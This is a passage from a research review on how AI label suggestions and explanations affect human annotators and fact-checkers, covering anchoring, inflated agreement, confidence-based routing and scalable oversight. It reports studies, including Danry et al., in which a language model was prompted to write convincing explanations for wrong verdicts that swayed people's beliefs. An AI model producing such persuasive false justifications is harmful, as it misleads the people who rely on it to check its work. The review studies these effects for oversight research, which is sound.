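4. The AI matches an annotator on every copied item and on 58% of the rest. Its measured accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.58, or about 83%.

If *k* is the kappa without suggestions and *c* the share of items each annotator copies, the new kappa in this model is

*k + c² × (1 − k)*

The annotators are as accurate as before overall, but they make different mistakes. From a baseline of 70%, their accuracy rises to 88% where the AI is right and falls to 28% where it is wrong. Majority voting also becomes less useful. Three unassisted annotators would reach 78.4% accuracy by voting, but three who copy the AI's labels this often would reach only 73%.

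The AI's accuracy has surprisingly little effect on kappa. The next table varies the AI's accuracy but keeps the annotators and the copying rate the same. Without suggestions, the annotators have an accuracy of 70% and a kappa of 0.16 in every row.

| AI's true accuracy | Accuracy of assisted labels | Kappa with suggestions | AI's measured accuracy against unassisted labels | AI's measured accuracy against assisted labels |
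|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 0.39 | 50% | 80% |
| 70% | 70% | 0.46 | 58% | 83% |
| 90% | 82% | 0.54 | 66% | 86% |

An AI that chose labels by tossing a coin would make the labels 12 percentage points less accurate, but it would more than double kappa and appear to be right 80% of the time. A project that looked only at agreement would count its introduction as a success. Unassisted labels can also make an AI look worse than it is. In the bottom row, an AI that is right 90% of the time scores only 66% against them, because the annotators' own errors count against it. Its score of 86% against assisted labels happens to be closer to the truth. A project therefore can't learn anything about the AI from a rise in measured performance after pre-labelling until someone checks a sample of the labels in another way.

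Real errors are seldom independent, because some items are hard for everyone. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) analyses this mathematically. Mistakes that a language model and crowdworkers share raise the measured agreement between them without raising the model's agreement with the true labels. The paper estimates the size of this effect using items on which three experts all agree, and treats their verdict as almost certainly correct. A labelling project could make the same estimate with a small expert-labelled sample.

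### When a suggestion corrects a slip

The copying model leaves out the main argument for pre-labelling, which is that it can catch careless mistakes. Someone labelling thousands of items will overlook things they would recognise at once if a colleague pointed them out. An AI's suggestion can draw attention to them in the same way. When it does, agreement and accuracy both rise, because two people rarely make a careless mistake on the same item.

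*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling what people's remarks reveal about them, found several cases where a language model caught something annotators had missed. In one, the annotators had not recognised the Italian remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. Annotators saw the model's labels only after making a first judgement, because of the risk of anchoring. The example therefore shows that a model can catch slips, but not that people would label better if they saw its labels from the start.

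Some projects have shown annotators suggested labels from the start without obvious harm. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, compared marking up sentence structure by hand with correcting the output of an accurate parser, a program that works out how words in a sentence depend on one another. Correcting was faster and more consistent, with no loss of quality. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* describes a similar result for marking personal details in 2,100 pathology reports, but cautions that a poorer tool might lower quality. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), student annotators rejected many of a model's wrong suggestions about tweets. The paper infers that they were not especially prone to accepting the model's errors, but this evidence is weak without a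 count of the wrong suggestions they accepted.

Berzak and colleagues tested the Penn Treebank's conclusion more directly. Five MIT students, who had trained for two months and then annotated grammar for five more, produced three versions of the labels for 360 sentences by learners of English. For one version, a student labelled each sentence from scratch and another reviewed the labels. For the other two, a student corrected the output of a parser, Turbo for one version and RBG for the other. The students who reviewed or corrected labels did not know whether a person or a program had produced them.

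Scored against the human-made labels, both parsers gave about 82% of words the right link to the rest of the sentence and the right grammatical role. But when each was scored against a corrected version of its own output, Turbo got 89% and RBG got 88%. If researchers had built their answer key by correcting one parser's output, they would have wrongly concluded that it was clearly better than the other. Each parser also gained two or three points when scored against the other's corrected output, because the two made some of the same choices and the students had left them in place. The students didn't know the source of the labels they were correcting, so faith in machines can't explain this. Anchoring seems a better explanation, as it does for the New York annotators who saw "Suggested tags" with no mention of AI.

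Another student, who did not know the source of each label, then judged each disagreement between versions. The judges preferred the human-made label in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. When a student had approved a choice that only one parser had made, judges preferred the human-made alternative 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had made the same choice, they preferred it 52% to 58% of the time. Berzak and colleagues therefore propose that annotators correct the output where several parsers agree and label the rest from scratch.

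The comparison was slightly uneven because two people had worked on each human-made label and only one on each corrected label. In the 1993 test, no second person reviewed the labels made from scratch, which may partly explain why it had the opposite result. Review also raised agreement in a separate experiment on 300 newspaper sentences, in which two students labelled each sentence from scratch and a different person reviewed each version. Agreement on parts of speech rose from 94.8% to 95.7%, and agreement on links and roles together rose from 88.3% to 90.3%. Copying could not have caused the increase because the two versions had no common starting point.

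### Suggestions with a checkable answer

Many favourable results on pre-labelling rest on agreement between annotators who saw the same suggestions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, warn that this probably overstates quality. They cite a 2010 study by Karën Fort and Benoît Sagot, in which mistakes made with pre-labelling followed a pattern, while those of people working alone were more random. Their own experiment used a task with answers that experts had already established. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures taken from tables in company reports. A typical screen stated that a company's "Scope 3" emissions for 2020 were 533, according to the AI, and asked whether this was correct. (The scopes separate a company's direct emissions from those of the electricity it buys and those of its suppliers and customers.)

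The researchers, not an AI, wrote the suggestions, and they included errors like those that language models had made on the same kind of table. Each participant saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those had wrong suggestions.

How often people caught an error depended on what was wrong. They rejected 82% of suggestions with a mistyped or invented figure, and about 77% of those with a real figure from the wrong year or scope. They rejected only 31% of suggestions that broke the rules for which figures count, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% of people accepted the correct suggestion on one table, where seeing why it was correct required knowing two ways of accounting for electricity. So people were good at finding slips in the AI's supposed reading of a table but poor at finding errors of understanding, which another annotator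 is also most likely to miss.

These are failures to correct the AI, but they don't establish over-reliance in the strict sense, because no group worked without suggestions. Overall accuracy was between 66% and 68%. An annotator who rejected every suggestion would have scored 57%, and one who accepted them all would have scored 43%.

Beck and colleagues also varied the conditions of work:

- Half the annotators had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions and let more wrong ones through, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so accuracy barely changed. The researchers suggest giving the two jobs to different people, so that finding an error doesn't create more work for the person who finds it.
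- Half could win a bonus if they finished in the most accurate tenth. As in the DeepMind experiments, the bonus did not make people better at catching the AI's mistakes.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. This made no clear difference to how people treated the next seven.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,230 of the annotators had answered a survey on AI and automation at least a week earlier. Those with a less favourable view let fewer errors through and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. The annotators who hadn't taken the survey behaved like the more favourable half, which is a little worrying because few real projects select for scepticism. But the test favoured sceptics because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. If the AI were right nine times out of ten, sceptics would lose much more accuracy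 by rejecting correct suggestions.

### Whether expertise protects annotators

Medical imaging offers some of the clearest tests of experts, because researchers can establish what a scan shows. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which were false alarms. On the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating in 63.3% of readings without the AI and 23.3% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. The drops in the first two groups are over-reliance in the strict sense, although each figure comes from only 30 readings.

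Experience gave less protection in a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. The radiologists rated mammograms with a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers were right 19.8% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5%. When it was correct, both groups were right about 80% of the time, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. The fall therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, and would probably have been smaller if measured against unassisted readers. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which recorded people's answers before and after they saw an AI's feedback on X-rays, found much smaller changes. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by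 4.8 when it was wrong, or by 9.6 among students.

Experts also move towards the AI's suggestions on less clear-cut questions. In *The LLM Effect*, Alexander Choi and colleagues asked four policy specialists to identify the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two worked alone and produced a joint list of 27 topics. The other two began with 22 topics suggested by GPT-4, mostly merged or deleted them instead of adding their own, and finished with 12. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, five of which were absent from GPT-4's list. One of those five, policing and surveillance, took up little of the interviews, but the specialists insisted on keeping it.

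The specialists then labelled the paragraphs of four new interviews using the final list, each working on one interview with GPT-4's labels and one without. They agreed with GPT-4 far more when they saw its labels, but the rise in kappa ranged from 0.09 on one interview to 0.48 on another. GPT-4's apparent precision rose from 44% to 71.4% and its recall from 57.7% to 79.5%, much as its F1 had risen with crowdworkers. Unlike the crowdworkers, the specialists also worked much faster with the labels, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. With only four people and four interviews, the averages are rough. As in the MIT experiment, there was no independent gold label, so some of the changes in their labels may have been improvements.

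Without gold labels, researchers can look for harm by comparing annotators who saw suggestions with annotators who didn't. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) found that, in one of its subject areas, annotators with suggestions agreed more with each other than annotators without them. But pairs in which only one annotator had suggestions agreed about as often as pairs in which neither did, and the paper used this second comparison to judge how serious the bias was. In the copying model, when only one of two annotators copies an AI that is as accurate as they are, they still agree on 58% of items, the same as if neither had copied. The comparison can therefore detect suggestions that pull people away from the usual human answers, but it can miss heavy copying of an AI that matches people as often as they match each other.

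Another approach is to have the same experts repeat the work without the AI. For *Digital Registrar*, two pathologists extracted details from cancer reports by editing a language model's draft, and reached an average kappa of 0.844 over 41 types of information. When they labelled 196 of the cases again without the draft, kappa changed by only about 0.015 on average, and in 72 of 93 comparisons it didn't change at all. *Digital Registrar* reasonably concludes that the pathologists would have agreed about as well without the draft. The result is weaker evidence that they weren't copying, because they may have remembered some of the cases, and a kappa of 0.84 has little room to rise. In the copying model, annotators who copied three items in ten would raise it by only about 0.014. Comparing both sets of labels with the draft would be a better test, because copying would produce labels that matched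 the draft the first time but not the second.

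## AI verdicts with explanations

An annotator who sees only a suggested label can accept it or work out the answer herself. If the AI also gives its reasons, she can check those instead. She may learn a new fact from them, find the right line in a long document, or see that the AI misread the claim. Researchers and developers often add explanations hoping people will catch more of the AI's mistakes.

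An explanation can help an annotator spot a wrong verdict only if the reasons for wrong verdicts look worse than the reasons for right ones, and a language model can write a fluent case for either. For an experiment on news headlines, reported in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a headline and the opening words "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", and had it complete the sentence. The explanations they selected for right and wrong answers did not differ measurably in length, reading level, sentiment or subjectivity. An annotator who judges an explanation by how well it reads therefore has little chance of telling which answer is wrong.

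### Explanations compared with search results

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, ran an early test of explanations in fact-checking, using the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. The claims were unusually hard, because they came from a collection in which people had used Wikipedia to write claims that would fool others. Half were true, and each took at least two sentences of Wikipedia to verify. The 80 crowdworkers judged 20 claims each, in five groups of 16. (The paper gives a total of 1,500 judgements, but this design implies 1,600.) The groups received different help:

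- no help at all
- the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant
- ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, which it wrote from the same ten paragraphs
- a "contrastive" explanation, in which ChatGPT argued both that the claim was true and that it was false, with the two arguments side by side
- the ten paragraphs together with ChatGPT's verdict and explanation

People were right 59% of the time unassisted, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanations. They took 2.53 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and 1.01 minutes with an explanation. Explanations look like the better tool on these overall figures, but the results look different when split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

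| Help | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did 14 percentage points worse than people with no help, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed anything wrong. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT. Each participant saw only four or five wrong verdicts on average, so the figures for those verdicts are rough.

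People also rejected some correct explanations, most often because they relied on something they thought they knew or guessed. One participant accepted a false claim about a music room for well-behaved prisoners at Alcatraz because they seemed to remember it from a tour. ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims, so the explanation group would have scored slightly higher by copying every verdict.

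On average, people were about equally accurate with explanations and with paragraphs because of how often this model was right. If people kept the accuracy rates in the table, explanations would help more than paragraphs only when the AI was right on more than about 70% of claims. With an AI that was right 60% of the time, people would score about 66% with explanations and 69% with paragraphs. If it was right 90% of the time, they would score about 82% with explanations and 77% with paragraphs. Newer models are more accurate than GPT-3.5, which favours explanations, but the calculation assumes that people would check in the same way and that the remaining errors would be no harder to spot.

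#### Arguments for both answers

Contrastive explanations are much like a one-round debate. They significantly reduced over-reliance, raising accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong. But accuracy fell from 87% to 73% when the ordinary explanation was right. ChatGPT was right on 78% of claims, so these rates give an overall accuracy of about 69%, lower than with either the paragraphs or the ordinary explanations.

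The loss is easy to understand from one of the claims, that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT correctly put him fifth when arguing against the claim, but when arguing for it, repeated that he was third and attributed this to Wikipedia. A reader who saw only the two arguments couldn't tell which ranking Wikipedia gave.

The most common reason people wrote for their decisions (41.8%) was that one side was more convincing. In another 26.9%, people noticed that both sides led to the same answer, sometimes because ChatGPT had ignored the instruction to argue for the wrong one. This clue was useful, but it depended on ChatGPT not following instructions, and a better model might follow them.

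#### Reasons with the source text

Adding the paragraphs to the verdict and explanation should have let people check ChatGPT's reasons. The paper's introduction states that adding them significantly reduced over-reliance, but its detailed results do not support this. Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong rose from 35% to 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of 16. That 43% was also lower than the 54% that people reached with the paragraphs alone. Jain and colleagues later tested showing only the paragraphs on a larger scale.

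People who had both the explanation and the source paragraphs did use the paragraphs. When they overruled a wrong explanation, 63.5% of the reasons they gave came from the paragraphs. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people who had only the paragraphs. The explanation saved time only when people had no paragraphs to check it against.

### What reasons add to a verdict

Si and colleagues had no group that saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation. The over-reliance they found may therefore have come from the verdict, and the explanation may have added little. Danry and colleagues compared answers with and without explanations. Their 1,192 participants rated 20 headlines or trivia statements on a scale from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), saw an AI's answer, and could then change their rating. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and others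 saw the same answer with GPT-3's reasons. About half of the answers were wrong.

In the researchers' estimates for headlines, a wrong label without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72. In both cases, the explanation made the wrong label more persuasive, adding a little under half of the label's own effect.

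The study's best-known finding, that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones, is less secure because the researchers had not planned this comparison. They suggest that false explanations may have had more effect because they are more novel or emotional. It is also possible that people's first ratings already leaned towards the truth, which left honest explanations less room to move them.

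People who did well on a short test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not significantly less affected by wrong AI verdicts, with or without explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe a false one after reading a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suspect overconfidence, but they had no independent measure of what people knew.

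The experiment tested relatively strong wrong explanations, because the researchers discarded repetitive and poorly matched ones. An ordinary AI error may come with weaker reasons. The figures come from the 2024 preprint of a study that appeared in 2025 as *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. One of the preprint's trivia examples seems to be mislabelled. The preprint marks "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The results for headlines don't depend on this example.

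### Explanations with evidence one click away

A more recent experiment, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), found no sign that explanations increased over-reliance. It involved 208 crowdworkers and used Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. Each person saw eight claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. For each claim, the screen showed the AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened short extracts from online documents. Participants had up to five minutes to choose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research".

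The researchers varied three things. The AI's verdict was right on four claims and wrong on the other four, and within each set of four its certainty was above 50% on two claims and below 50% on two. Everyone saw all of these combinations. The third difference was between groups:

- One group saw an explanation of the verdict, which described how the documents supported it.
- Another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which listed points of agreement and conflict in the documents and how each affected the AI's certainty.
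- A control group saw the verdict and the percentage repeated as a sentence.

People used the AI's prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. They also used it more when its stated certainty was high (63%) than when it was low (47%). The type of explanation made no clear difference. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the final version of the study, reports a separate test on the wrong predictions. People used 39% of these when given explanations of the verdict, 32% when given explanations of uncertainty and 36% when given neither. Differences of this size could be due to chance. The study had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so it may have missed a small one.

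Explanations of uncertainty may have failed to help partly because some were hard to follow. Some participants described them as contradictory or confusing. One claim was that a windmill might never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI correctly called this false, with 31% certainty, but its explanation listed the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" as support for the claim, although the document quoted and rejected them.

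#### How people used the evidence

All but three participants opened at least some of the evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies of AI answers with links to outside web pages, people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time. The difference may come from having the extracts on the same screen, though the fact-checking task may also have made participants more careful.

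Participants said they had relied on the evidence in 68% of their decisions and on the explanation in 52%. Explanations seem to have replaced some reading. In the control group, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% of those who saw explanations of uncertainty and 57% of those who saw explanations of the verdict. Several participants said they had caught errors by comparing the explanation with the documents.

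Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people judge the AI successfully whatever explanation they saw. But every group had the evidence, so the study can't show that the evidence made the difference. Sun adds that people followed the AI 50% of the time when they said they had used the evidence and 64% when they had not. But people who already doubted the AI may have been more likely to check the evidence. Following the AI less often also doesn't necessarily mean judging better, since half of its verdicts were right.

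Participants could also safely choose "do more research" without finding the AI's mistake. The researchers first asked for a "true" or "false" answer, but people in the pilot mostly read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added the time limit to draw attention back to the AI's output. Most labelling projects need a true-or-false answer, so their annotators might behave more like the people in the pilot. That would be encouraging, but only three people tried the original version.

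### Readers and paid annotators

Ordinary readers also see AI fact-checks, but their reactions are less direct evidence about labelling. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some saw ChatGPT's assessment under every headline, some could click to reveal it, and some saw a fact-check written by a person.

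ChatGPT, again version 3.5, judged false headlines much more accurately than true ones. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13.

The researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. ChatGPT's assessments did not significantly change discernment, while human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. This difference doesn't show that readers respond better to human writing. The human fact-checks gave a clear and correct verdict every time, and most of their benefit came from greater belief in true headlines, where ChatGPT usually gave no verdict. The researchers also collected the data on human fact-checks a year later than the other data, at reviewers' request.

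ChatGPT's verdicts made people about 13 percentage points less likely to believe the true headlines it had called false, and 9 points more likely to believe the false headlines it was unsure about. The first result rests on four headlines and the second on two, so the exact sizes mean little. Still, the second result suggests that an "unsure" verdict can do harm, perhaps because some readers took it to mean that the headline might be true.

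When people could choose whether to see the assessments, about half opened nearly all of them and the rest opened very few. People who opened an assessment were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline, even when ChatGPT had correctly labelled it false. The assessment probably didn't cause the difference. DeVerna and colleagues suggest many people had already made up their minds and were looking for confirmation or wanted to see whether the AI was wrong.

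Unlike a reader scrolling through headlines, a paid annotator has to label every item, including those she has no interest in, and usually follows written guidelines. She may lose work if her labels are poor, which gives her more reason to check than the reader has, but she may also have hundreds of items to finish, which gives her more reason to save effort. Political loyalty matters less for a claim about Neptune's moons than for a headline about a political opponent. A reader who moves from 2 to 2.7 on a five-point scale has become less sure that a headline is false, but an annotator with the same doubts might still label it false. The headline studies are therefore better evidence that wrong explanations influence people than of how many labels those explanations would change.

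Evidence about professionals is more limited. According to Sun, a 2024 study by Schmitt and colleagues found that lay people with AI explanations identified untrustworthy news articles as accurately as professional journalists, but also that explanations could lead to over-reliance. Sun also cites work with practising fact-checkers which suggests that they need to know how an AI reached its answer. In their experiment, Warren and colleagues removed the names of sources and told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Professionals would probably object to this, as the crowdworkers did. Some crowdworkers looked for clues in the format and language of the extracts, and some put more trust in extracts that contained statistics, although they did not know where the numbers came from.

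### When an explanation is cheap to check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations rarely help people and AI perform better together than either does alone, and they emphasise verifiability. An explanation helps if it makes the verdict easier to check or makes a check more likely to expose an error. But it can also make the verdict look well supported, so that the annotator underestimates the chance that the AI is wrong and doesn't check. Ease of checking varies much more among written reasons about a factual claim than among highlighted routes through a maze.

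The easiest check is whether the explanation supports the verdict, because it needs no outside information. It was also the check people used most in the experiment by Si and colleagues. When people who had only ChatGPT's explanation to go on overruled a wrong one, 40.7% of the reasons they gave were that it contradicted itself. For example, one claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A newer model will probably contradict itself less often, which would leave annotators without their most useful clue.

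Annotators can also check whether the reasons, if true, would prove the verdict. One explanation in the study by Danry and colleagues supported a headline about Newsmax, a conservative American broadcaster, planning to expand. The reasons given were that Newsmax had backed Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager, both of which could be true without any plan to expand. Deceptive explanations with gaps in their logic were less persuasive for false headlines, by about 0.35 points on the five-point scale, but the effect for true headlines was not significant. This check can't catch a logical argument based on an invented fact, such as ChatGPT's case for putting Joe Torre third.

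An annotator needs the source to detect an invented fact. The check is quick if the explanation quotes a line and she can see that line in context, and slow if she has to find it among ten paragraphs averaging 188 words each. This may be why the paragraphs did so little to stop ChatGPT's wrong explanations from misleading people. Warren and colleagues used short extracts, and their explanations stated which document each quotation came from. That should have made checking easier, but people without explanations rejected wrong verdicts about as often as those who had them.

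The wording of a claim also affects how easily an annotator can check the verdict. Qwen judged "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics" to be true, with 73% certainty. One of its own documents, from a company that sells plastic-free tea bags, stated that not all tea bags contain plastic. Because one exception refutes a claim about all tea bags, an annotator could catch the error by reading that sentence and confirming that the exception was real. No single sentence could have proved the verdict right. For claims that something exists or has happened at least once, one good source can be enough for confirmation, but no single source can rule the claim out.

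Omissions are the hardest flaw to detect in an explanation. Si and colleagues' search program missed at least some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims. On those claims ChatGPT's accuracy was 67.6%, compared with 80.4% when the retrieved paragraphs contained all the evidence, and people's accuracy was lower too. When evidence is missing, an explanation can be consistent, logical and faithful to every paragraph on the screen but still be wrong. An annotator can discover this only by searching for the missing evidence herself, which takes at least as much work as checking the claim without the AI.

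## Evidence without a verdict, and routing by AI confidence

To use an AI's research without passing on its mistakes, a project could show annotators the sources the AI found but hide its conclusions. It could also accept the AI's labels where the AI seems reliable and ask people only about the rest. Jain and colleagues tried both in the DeepMind study, hoping for complementarity, a better result than either people or AI achieve alone.

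Their wider aim was to learn how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them at a task. In *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers describes the set-up as a kind of sandwich, in which the AI is a better fact-checker than the crowdworkers but a worse one than the experts. The experts' labels show how far AI help can raise the crowdworkers' accuracy.

### The sentences and the AI rater

The 1,918 sentences came from replies that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave in late 2023 and early 2024. A program split each reply into sentences, and annotators judged each sentence with the whole reply in view. They often needed that context. For example, only the sentences before "These elements act as fertilizers for algae" identify the elements as phosphorus and nitrogen. Annotators could also answer "Unsupported" or "Disputed", which the researchers counted as "Inaccurate".

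The AI rater splits the sentence into claims and searches for pages that support or contradict each one. Each query returns about five results with short snippets, and the AI keeps searching until it has enough evidence to decide. It then selects quotations, which a program checks against the snippets, and explains what they imply. It rates each claim and then the sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim does.

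The AI's rating was the majority verdict from its 50 attempts, and its confidence score was the share of usable attempts that reached that verdict. If 20 of 33 usable attempts end in "Accurate" and 13 in "Inaccurate", the rating is "Accurate" and the confidence is 61%. Because there are only two possible verdicts, confidence can't fall below 50%.

Annotators who received AI help saw only one of these attempts. To choose it, the researchers trained a second model on human raters' preferences between pairs of fact-checks, then picked the attempt this model scored highest among those with the majority verdict. When that verdict was wrong, annotators therefore saw the version of the mistake that raters would probably have liked best, which may have made the AI's errors harder to spot than in an ordinary attempt.

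### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

Under confidence-based routing, a project accepts the AI's label when its confidence is high and sends the rest to people. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at 0.62. The sentence with 20 matching attempts out of 33 would go to a person, but the AI's label would have been accepted with one more vote for "Accurate". Only 280 sentences, about 15% of the set, were at or below the threshold.

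| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 sent to people | The other 1,638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% | 92.3% |
| Majority vote of unassisted people | 80.6% | 71.3% | 82.2% |
| Routing | 89.3% | 71.3% | 92.3% |

The last column follows from the first two. (The paper's appendix gives the people's majority vote as 84.7% on the full set, which would put it at about 87% in the last column, still behind the AI.) Routing was significantly more accurate than the AI alone, and so achieved complementarity. The size of the improvement depends on two things:

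*gain over the AI alone = share sent to people × (people's accuracy on that share − the AI's accuracy on it)*

People were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on the sentences they received, but they received only 14.6% of the 1,918 sentences, or about one in seven. The overall gain was therefore about 1.6 points, or some 30 sentences. A project might value the saving in labour more than this gain in accuracy.

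Routing cannot correct errors the AI makes with high confidence. The strawberry sentence, which the AI labelled with 95% confidence, would not have reached an annotator. About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences above the threshold, which nobody checked. Even if people had correctly labelled all 280 sentences routed to them, overall accuracy would have been about 93.5%.

#### Choosing the threshold

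Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold because it gave the best result on the same sentences they used to measure that result. A threshold chosen this way partly fits chance features of those sentences, so 89.3% is probably slightly too high. They acknowledge that they had no separate set for choosing it. When they later repeated the exercise with fresh human labels, the best thresholds were between 0.62 and 0.72. This suggests that the choice doesn't depend heavily on one set of human labels, but the sentences and the AI's votes were the same as before. A project with a different model or different material would have to find its own threshold, using a sample with trustworthy gold labels.

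It would also need to check that the AI is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, and likewise at other levels. The DeepMind rater came fairly close, but other systems have not. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) set a modest test for a cheap model called Jev. On the median task, at least 15% of items had to have a confidence of 0.9 or more, and at least 85% of those items had to be labelled correctly. Jev was that confident on 38% of items, but only 81.5% of those labels were correct. On a task about empathy, it was that confident on 78% of items and right on only 38% of those. A project that accepted these labels unchecked would have mislabelled nearly half of all its items.

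How a project measures an AI's confidence affects how useful that measure is. *TRAE* (2026) describes a system for labelling text on companies' environmental, social and governance records. A single model tended to overstate its confidence, but confidence was a better guide when the system considered only items on which several AI agents agreed. The DeepMind rater also checks for agreement, but only between repeated attempts by one model, which can make the same mistake 50 times. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) replaces confidence with agreement between independent models. When the models disagree, people see both answers, so no single suggestion anchors them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Louis and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence and repeated sampling with probes, which estimate from a model's internal activity whether its answer is correct.

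### Nine kinds of help with the uncertain sentences

An AI that reaches the wrong verdict may still have found the right page, so it might help people even with the sentences that routing sends them, which are the ones it is worst at. Jain and colleagues therefore showed nine groups of annotators different parts of the AI's output and gave a tenth group no help. Each group had about 72 people, who labelled an average of 36 sentences each.

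The table gives individual annotators' accuracy on the 280 sentences, without majority voting. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from the group without help.

| What annotators saw | All 280 | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% (better) | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
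| Quotations and reasoning | no clear change | better | no clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and confidence | no clear change | better | no clear change |
| Verdict | no clear change | better | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | no clear change | better | worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% (no clear change) | 86% (better) | about 45% (worse) |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | no clear change | 84% (better) | worse |
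| Two fact-checks with opposite verdicts | 64.9% (no clear change) | no clear change | no clear change |

(The groups with reasoning also had the search results. The 45% follows from the two figures before it.)

Quotations without reasoning or a verdict were the only form of help that raised overall accuracy. They raised it when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did not measurably lower it when the verdict was wrong. Si and colleagues had found a similar pattern with retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs, in much smaller groups.

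The search results alone made little difference, although the quotations came from their snippets. So the AI seems to have helped most by choosing what to read. Annotators who had only the search results also took longest over each sentence, perhaps because they had to choose what to read themselves. None of the nine kinds of help saved time compared with working alone.

Reasoning with verdicts had the largest effects, raising people's accuracy by about 15 percentage points where the AI was right and lowering it by about 16 where it was wrong. As with ChatGPT's explanations, the net effect depends on how often the AI is right. At the accuracy rates in the table, verdicts with reasoning would beat quotations alone once the AI was right on more than about 74% of items. It was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, because routing had already removed the easier ones. Jain and colleagues conclude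 that a project should test kinds of help on the items that its routing will send to people. Across the full set, the AI was right often enough for verdicts with reasoning to beat quotations alone, but using the AI's labels directly would be more accurate still.

The two opposed fact-checks had no clear effect. They were twice as long as the next longest form of help, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many annotators ignored them. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue for both sides, one of several reasons their result may differ from those of other debate experiments.

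#### How firm the evidence result is

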